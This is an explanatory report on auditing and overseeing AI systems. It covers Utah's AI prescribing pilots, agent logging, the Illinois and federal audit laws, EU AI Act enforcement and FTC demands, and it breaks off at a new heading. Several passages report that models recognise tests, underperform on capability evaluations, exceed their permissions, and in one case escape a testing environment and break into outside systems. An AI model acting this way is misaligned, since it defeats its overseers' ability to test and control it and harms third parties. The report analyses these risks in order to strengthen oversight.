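Utah is testing a way to reduce human review gradually. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system diagnoses acne and prescribes treatments applied to the skin. The system may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

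ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, covering up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

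The records of the first 100 patients should show what the AI recommended and whether the physicians accepted it. They won't show whether the physicians would have chosen the same treatment on their own, unless the physicians recorded a choice before seeing the AI's. An agreement rate calculated from these records also gives a disagreement over two similar creams the same weight as one over a missed allergy.

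The state partly addresses that problem by requiring that the AI miss no "hard stops", the rules that block unsuitable patients. However, if no pregnant patient applies during this stage, a perfect record doesn't show whether the AI would have stopped one. Simulated patients can fill that gap, and the state says that independent firms stress-test the safeguards. The first stage may also last only four weeks, while acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so its records are better evidence of agreement with physicians than of whether patients got better.

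When physicians review cases after the AI has prescribed, the records can show how the system performs without anyone approving its decisions first. They can also show how well mistakes are corrected, if Nolla logs when the AI issued each prescription, when a physician reviewed it and when someone contacted the patient. A patient could use the wrong treatment for a week before the review, so even complete records from this stage can't show that oversight prevented a mistake.

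The state can use the monthly sample to estimate an error rate, but not to check the care of any particular patient outside the sample. Physicians must also review every escalation and side effect, but this helps only when the AI or the patient notices a problem. A treatment that is harmless but useless might not lead to an escalation or a reported side effect.

Every prescription also goes out under the licence of an overseeing physician. During the first stage, physicians will have reviewed each one beforehand. In the sampling stage, the physician named on a prescription may never have seen it. The patient can still tell from the name who is responsible for the prescription, but the name is no longer evidence that a physician reviewed it.

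In a pilot that Utah began earlier, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Utah's medical board worried that prescriptions would be renewed without enough clinical oversight, and the state pointed to the full physician review in the pilot's first phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The state later changed the condition for leaving that phase from 250 filled prescriptions overall to 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, 250 successful renewals of one common drug could have ended advance review for drugs whose renewals physicians had hardly checked.

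Nolla must report critical failures and severe adverse events within 24 hours, which triggers a pause and a return to full physician review. The state could test this fallback too. If the service issues 300 prescriptions a day and two physicians each spend three minutes on every prescription, full review takes 30 hours of physicians' time a day. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm, so the company has good reason to keep enough physicians available.

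It is less clear how much of this the state will see. The state's office says companies submit agreement rates, hard-stop logs, escalation rates and complaints, and that it verifies the key figures. The office's director listed less when describing the monthly reports in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, mentioning "the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". Those figures alone couldn't show whether a physician's review was useful.

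### Agents that act without approval

Nolla's AI makes one main decision per patient, but an agent that handles a bank's customer service might take 2,000 actions a day, such as looking up accounts, changing addresses and sending emails. At 30 seconds each, approving them all would take nearly 17 hours. The bank would need more than two full-time employees to supervise one agent, and they would probably start clicking "approve" without reading.

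The bank therefore has to combine several controls. It can use permissions to prevent some actions altogether, for example by giving the agent no access to the payment system. A person can approve the few actions that are hard to undo, such as closing an account. Magentic-UI, the agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, already asks for approval before irreversible actions. Reviewers can check a sample of the rest afterwards, sized according to how rare the errors are. Reviewing 5% of the 2,000 actions would take 50 minutes.

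Sampling works only for actions that the bank can still correct when a reviewer finds the mistake. Reviewers should also sample whole tasks. Looking up a customer's address, exporting a file and sending an email are each routine, but an agent that does all three could have sent the customer's data to a stranger.

For these checks, the log needs to record:

- the agent, its software version, the task and the person who assigned it
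- the time of each action, the tool used and the exact values entered
- the permission that allowed the action
- the result, as reported by the system that received it
- any approval, with the approver's name and what they saw
- blocked attempts, alarms and stops

The record of an action's result should come from the system that received the action, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In the pizza task, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

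The bank should store the log where the agent can't change it, and regularly check that it is complete. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own internal agents, so even a leading developer can't assume its monitoring covers everything. An examiner can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records from other systems. If the email server recorded 412 messages from the agent and the log contains only 409, the bank needs to explain why three are missing.

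## Who audits, with what access, and what an audit can show

Three emails missing from the bank's log show that its records are incomplete, but not whether the agent gives customers bad advice or whether anyone has lost money by following it. An auditor could investigate any of these three issues, but each requires different evidence, and a company that does well on one may do badly on another.

An audit of *procedures* compares what a company did with what it was supposed to do. At the bank, the auditor might take the last 50 releases of the loan model and check that the head of credit risk approved each one before it went live. An audit of *behaviour* tests the system, for example by submitting the same application under two postcodes. An audit of *outcomes* examines what happened to people, such as which applicants the bank refused and how many borrowers repaid.

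Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing any language model that scores above 80% on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. A new model scores 79%, the required committee meets, and the developer releases the model. An audit of procedures would find nothing wrong. An audit of behaviour, with harder questions or more skilled testers, might draw out far more knowledge of biological weapons than the model showed on the test. An audit of outcomes would detect a problem only after someone had used the model to hurt people.

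Outcomes are good evidence about a loan model, because the bank makes thousands of decisions a month and learns within a year or two how many borrowers default. They are poor evidence about rare disasters. That is one reason why the new American laws on frontier models look mainly at procedures. (The bank's own conformity assessment under the EU AI Act isn't an audit of any kind, because nobody independent does it.)

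### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the main way the act goes beyond the laws of California and New York. The audits are a legal duty, unlike the use of auditors promised under the voluntary White House accord.

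The text published by the Illinois General Assembly applies the duty to *large frontier developers*, companies that train a frontier model and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Act does not require an audit of a bank that only builds on such a model. It also covers only *catastrophic risk*, roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An auditor could therefore find that a developer fully complied even if its model gave terrible mortgage advice.

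Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to have a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who arrived that month would have almost nothing to examine under Illinois law. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public might not see a first report until 2029.

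The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment conditional on the audit's results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns the developer's shares, but an auditor that also sells the developer $5 million of consulting a year could argue that a contract isn't an interest. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year.

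The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and take no notes or copies. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since the files could include instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. But if the developer forbids notes, a second auditor can't check the first one's work, because nobody can later retrace how the first auditor reached a conclusion.

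The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real power. It must also name the audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

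Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where it can, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

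### The developer's yardstick and the state's copy

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, such as how it sets danger thresholds, protects its model's parameters and manages the risks of using its models internally. The section doesn't set the thresholds itself. The auditor can therefore find that a framework omits one of the ten subjects, or that the developer broke its own rules, but has no standard for judging whether those rules are too weak.

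Auditing developers against their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises ten tests before each release and runs nine can be fined under the Act for deviating from its framework, while one that promises two and runs both has complied. Making frameworks public limits the problem a little, because customers and rivals can see what each company promised, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The audit would also catch a company that advertises a test and then quietly skips it to meet a launch date, which is serious misconduct.

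The rules on reporting safety incidents are in Section 15, not Section 10. The auditor examines how the developer's framework deals with incidents, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported each incident to the state within 72 hours.

The second weakness is that the state can receive a report with the key evidence redacted. Suppose an auditor writes that a developer raised a biological-risk threshold from 60% to 75% two days after its new model scored 68%. The developer could argue that public safety requires it to remove the test and all three numbers. The Attorney General would read only that the developer "changed a threshold", which is no evidence of misconduct. The state may ask to see the report, but the Act gives it only "access to the third party's report, with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*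 (2026) likewise finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy.

Oddly, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to hold some. The Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to sue first, and the evidence for those grounds may be in the redacted passages.

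### California, New York and the federal bill

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose many of the same duties as Illinois's law, but neither requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois audit requirement has "no analog" in either. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a developer that hardly uses any could comply by saying so.

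In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to hire *independent verification organisations*, private auditors that the federal government licenses. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), these auditors would report every six months, and the government could order extra audits after an incident or a substantial modification. Their reports would have to state any limits on the assessment. The Illinois Act requires an auditor's report to describe what the auditor reviewed, but doesn't expressly require it to list what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

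The two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees. In August another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking a September markup and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

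| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Audits one year after enactment |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual | Annual, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Yardstick | None | None | Section 10 and the developer's framework | The developer's framework; the verifier also judges adequacy |
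| Audit report for government | None | None | Redacted | Redacted, though one clause seems to give a federal official the full text |

The annual audit provision in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois wording, with some useful changes. It would give the auditor timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems", whereas Illinois mentions only materials. An Illinois auditor who wants to interview an engineer has to argue that the interview counts as material. That argument is reasonable, because nobody can judge whether a safety chief has real power from a job description, but the federal wording would make it unnecessary.

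The bill doesn't make clear whether the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would run the system, would receive unredacted audit reports. One clause gives the Under Secretary the redacted report, but another requires a developer that redacts any publication under the same section to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The second clause's wording suggests that it covers audit reports. If it does, it would close the main gap in the Illinois law, though only for one official.

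The bill would also change which companies must be audited. It covers those that, over 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in spending would need only an Illinois audit, and might soon need none, because the bill would pre-empt the three state laws.

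### Asking a verifier whether the rules are good enough

The bill's most ambitious part applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* counts roughly five such companies. Each would retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier could therefore report that a company followed its rules but that those rules were inadequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

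According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026), "adequate" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected harm is $20 billion a year and the model fails. No test can currently show which probability is closer to the truth, so two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about it by a factor of 200.

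Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, regards this flexibility as a strength because detailed technical standards in a statute would soon be out of date, while a verifier can update its methods as models and safety practices change. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, gives a similar reason for the June draft's use of private organisations, which it calls more agile than a federal regulator.

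Agility could also mean that verifiers compete by being lenient. To guard against this, the bill would have the government license the verifiers and set conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they were independent of the industry. This supervision depends on a capable supervisor. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill does little to set up an office for the Under Secretary's jobs, which include writing the rules for frameworks, licensing the verifiers and reviewing every incident report. Three of the sets of rules would be due within 180 days.

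### What each level of access can reveal

What auditors find depends heavily on how much access the developer gives them. The table starts with the access any customer has, and each later row adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What an auditor can detect | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the public service | Harmful or unequal answers to the questions asked | Whether the model refused or a filter blocked it |
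| The model without filters, with its reasoning and logs | What it can do when safeguards fail, and what happened in real use | Failures that neither the tests nor users have triggered |
| Training records, code and all test results | Undeclared data, skipped tests, thresholds changed after a bad score | Anything nobody recorded |
| Parameters, activations and permission to fine-tune | Concealed abilities, safeguards that come off easily, signs that the model recognises a test | A complete account of how the model works |
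| Private interviews with staff | Ignored objections, rushed reviews, records written afterwards | What nobody at the company knows |

If an auditor asks a public chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it declines, the auditor learns only that the service worked on that occasion. A filter may have blocked an answer that the model would have given. In that case, the public's safety depends on the filter, and a thief who copied the model without the filter would get the answer. The auditor has to test the model with the filter off to find out whether the model would refuse on its own.

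Even then, a model might fail a test of dangerous capabilities because it has learned to decline or is answering below its ability. An auditor with permission to fine-tune the model can train it briefly on correct answers to similar questions. If its score jumps from 20% to 85% after a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already and the first score understated it.

An auditor with access to internals can answer almost any question about the four-weight loan model. With a large language model, that access mostly helps the auditor investigate a specific suspicion, such as that the model is treating an exercise as a test.

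Interviews are inexpensive and find problems that computational tests would miss. For example, the minutes of a release meeting may record unanimous approval, while an engineer remembers that two people objected and the chair told them to put their objections in writing later. Auditors should choose which staff to interview and speak to them without managers present. Outsiders also cannot see some systems. METR could find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents only because OpenAI let it examine a system that customers never see.

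A regulator doesn't need all five levels of access for every claim. Checking that a bank's chatbot answers in Polish takes only a few questions. Testing the claim that a model can't help an amateur make a pathogen requires the unfiltered model, fine-tuning and skilled testers, so an auditor who had access only to the public service shouldn't sign a report that makes this claim.

### How many clean tests are enough

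Even a well-equipped auditor can run only a limited number of tests, and a simple formula shows how much confidence they justify. Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%, the figure used earlier for a bank's explanations. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one failure support only a rate below about 1.6%.

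A failure rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable for a loan model's explanations, but it's a poor result for a language model that has 10 million conversations a day, because up to 100,000 of them could go wrong. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow 1,000 failures a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300, and passing every trial in English is weak evidence that a system will work in Polish. Attackers also don't ask typical questions. If a random rewording of a forbidden request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, someone who automatically tries 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To test resistance to attacks, auditors need people who try hard to break the system, and this testing produces a list of successful attacks rather than a failure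 rate.

The auditor also has to recognise each failure. If the grading software misses a fifth of them, 300 trials provide only as much evidence as about 240, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.25%.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit can show much less if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A loan formula can't do this, because it gives an invented applicant the same score as a real one with the same details. But a language model can pick up clues, such as an overly neat scenario, a made-up company name or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

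Suppose a model never fails when it detects signs of a test, and it detects them in 270 of the auditor's 300 trials. Only the other 30 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't detect them. If the auditor sees no failures, the result then supports a failure rate below 10%, not 1%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 trials to support the 1% figure. If the model detects signs of a test in all 300 trials, they put no limit on how often it fails in real use. In practice, the auditor doesn't know in how many trials this happened, and so doesn't know which of these figures to report.

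In 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in the model's internal activity that it suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. An auditor who read only its answers and written reasoning would have counted those trials as ordinary. Written reasoning may also become less useful to auditors if newer models' chains of thought keep getting harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

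A model that recognises a test may behave just as it would otherwise. But the auditor needs evidence of this, which the 3/n rule can't provide.

The auditor could replay real conversations, with personal details removed, because these contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented ones do. The auditor could also compare the model's behavior in tests with logs of its behavior in use. If an agent never exceeds its permissions in 3,000 tests but does so 12 times in 3,000 real tasks, the tests have failed to detect a behavior that occurs in use. With access to activations, the auditor can also look for signs that the model suspects a test and report results separately for trials with and without them, although the tools for detecting these signs make mistakes. All of this requires far more access than the public service gives, and an Illinois developer could dispute whether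 "materials" includes the right to run such experiments.

### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City has the longest record with compulsory algorithm audits. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. This gives a clear measure of outcomes, but the law sets no minimum score. An employer could report that its tool selects one group half as often as another, a ratio of 0.5, and still comply. That is far below the 0.8 rule of thumb in US employment law, and the figure might be used against the employer in a discrimination case.

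*Null Compliance* (2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit online and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and one that decides it isn't doesn't have to publish anything, including that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no covered tool or is ignoring the law. The published audits may also be unrepresentative, since an employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

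The city agency in charge did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed compliance (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to most of the recommendations.

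Illinois will probably avoid the problem of not knowing who owes an audit. Only a handful of companies with that much revenue train frontier models, and they have to file a disclosure statement with the state, which publishes the list. Anyone can notice if a listed company posts no audit, but it is harder to tell whether the audits are any good.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act has tighter rules on who may audit. Its Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. A firm can't audit a platform if it sold that platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor can enter the premises and question staff, and it gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments"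 or "negative". If the platform removes confidential passages from the public version, Article 42 requires it to send the complete report to the European Commission and the national regulator. Illinois could adopt that rule without making trade secrets public.

The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. Some duties are easy to audit, such as giving users a way to appeal when a platform removes a post. It is harder to audit whether platforms have assessed the risks they pose to elections or children's health and reduced them by reasonable means, because the law sets no numerical standard for "reasonable". The auditor again has to judge the company largely by its own account of the risk.

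It's hard to tell how much the audits have added to enforcement. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any audit report existed.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the Digital Services Act all let the company choose and pay its auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the auditor may worry that an unfavorable report will keep it from being hired next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement can damage audits.

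Gujarat required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The other plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

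Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke, but repeat measurements put the share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. In the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports to reach the regulator.

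The trial introduced random assignment, the central fund, the repeat visits and the bonus together, so it can't show which contributed most to the result. Its audits were also easier to check than an audit of a frontier model. Chimney emissions have a numerical limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later, whereas no instrument can measure whether a developer's safety framework is adequate.

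Much of a frontier audit consists of facts a second team could check, such as whether the company ran a test before the launch, what the score was, who approved the release, and whether the threshold changed. A state could have another team repeat a random fifth of each audit and publish how often the two teams disagreed. Illinois could also pay auditors from the fees it will charge large developers from January 2027 to administer the Act, if the legislature allowed that use. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few firms have the necessary expertise and some may already work for the companies they would audit. But if six firms were qualified and two had conflicts of interest, a regulator could still pick one of the other four at random.

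The repeat checks would require the full audit report, the auditor's notes and renewed access to the developer's files, none of which Illinois law guarantees the state.

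## What happens when evidence is refused, missing or false

The Illinois Attorney General may have to judge a developer from a redacted audit report, but EU authorities can demand the original records and fine a company that withholds them. A bank with a loan-scoring model will answer to a national authority, usually its financial supervisor, while the developer of a large language model answers to the European Commission.

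### Demanding records from a bank

Once the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the authority can demand the loan model's documentation and the data the bank used to train and test it. Article 74(12) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, grants "full access" to both, limited to what the authority needs for its work. Under paragraph 13 of *Article 74*, the authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the model meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the bank's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

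Suppose the authority suspects that the bank's model uses postcodes. It can look for postcodes in the training data and submit the same application under two addresses. If these checks show whether it does, the bank can refuse to hand over the code. If approvals change with the address and nothing in the documentation explains why, the authority has a good case for seeing the code.

Missing documentation is a violation in itself. Article 18 requires the bank to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes into service. If the documentation isn't available and the bank doesn't correct this, Article 83 lets the authority restrict or withdraw the model without proving that it treated anyone unfairly.

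The fines are less well designed. Under Article 99, breaking the main duties carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the limits are €60 million and €20 million. A bank whose records would prove a serious breach may therefore be tempted to submit misleading ones, unless it expects the authority to find out and fine it for both.

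### Demanding records from a language model's developer

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has three escalating powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under Article 91, it can request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

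Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The same limit applies whether a developer breaks its main duties, ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, so the developer has less to gain from a false answer than the bank does.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, request access to the model's source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure, including all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluation. This is sensible because a developer that saw the test questions could train the model to pass them.

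Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence of an infringement. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a new request for documents, restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A developer that gave false figures in 2026 could therefore still be fined in 2030 if an employee reported it then.

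### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, while others, on copyright and transparency, went especially to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

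The safety questions became more urgent that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. In September a Commission spokesperson had pointed out that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

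*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. These are still only requests for information. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow them with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

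Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. One difficulty may be that the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and an agent that escapes during a test may run on an unreleased model. If that reading is right, the Commission could find it hardest to demand evidence about unreleased models, which the public knows least about.

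### Consumer law and safety records in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain many of the same records without an AI law. It enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and can use *civil investigative demands*, a kind of subpoena, to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. It sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

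The request for marketing materials shows how consumer law can reach safety records. If a developer advertises that its agents can't leave their testing environment, but its internal reports describe three escapes, those reports are evidence that the advertisement was false. The FTC can hold the company to its advertised claim without needing a technical standard.

This works less well against a company that made no promises. The FTC would then have to show unfairness, which requires a substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may not have injured or misled any consumer.

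A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Knowingly giving a federal agency false information can be a crime.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony is useful when records are missing, because an executive can say under oath whether a test took place and who decided not to record it. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. That is plausible, since in a 2021 settlement the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

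This broad power lets the FTC choose its targets. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects to keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC says more organisations will get demands, but a developer cannot know in advance which records it will have to produce. A statute like California's at least applies the same duties to every developer above a threshold.

### When a missing record helps the person who sues

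The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people their own way to obtain evidence. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Suppose a patient suffers brain damage after hospital software fails to sound an alarm. She has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, she first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a nurse's note that her heart rate fell and no alarm sounded. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and the version history, as far as is necessary and proportionate.

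If the developer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the software was defective. The developer can rebut this presumption, for example by proving that the alarm sounded and somebody muted it. The patient must still prove her injury and its cause, although the court presumes the causal link if the injury is typical of such a defect.

A developer that never kept the records has nothing to disclose, so this presumption may not help the patient. But the court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. One example in the Directive's preamble is a product without the logging that the law requires. The AI Act's logging duty for medical devices doesn't start until August 2028, so before then the patient would need to rely on a logging requirement in another law.

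If the software is too complex for a claimant to prove her case even with the developer's evidence, she can ask the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both. She must show that whatever she asks the court to presume is likely. This could matter a lot for neural networks that nobody can fully explain.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Claimants depend on that law because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, the patient's court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

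An applicant whom a loan model wrongly refuses can't claim under the Directive, which doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have created similar disclosure rules for claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Discrimination law offers a partial substitute. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected job applicant any information could be one factor in a finding of apparent discrimination, which the employer then has to disprove. EU rules on racial and sex discrimination in services shift the burden of proof similarly, so a bank that refuses to say anything about its model takes a comparable risk.

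### Who may see a trade secret

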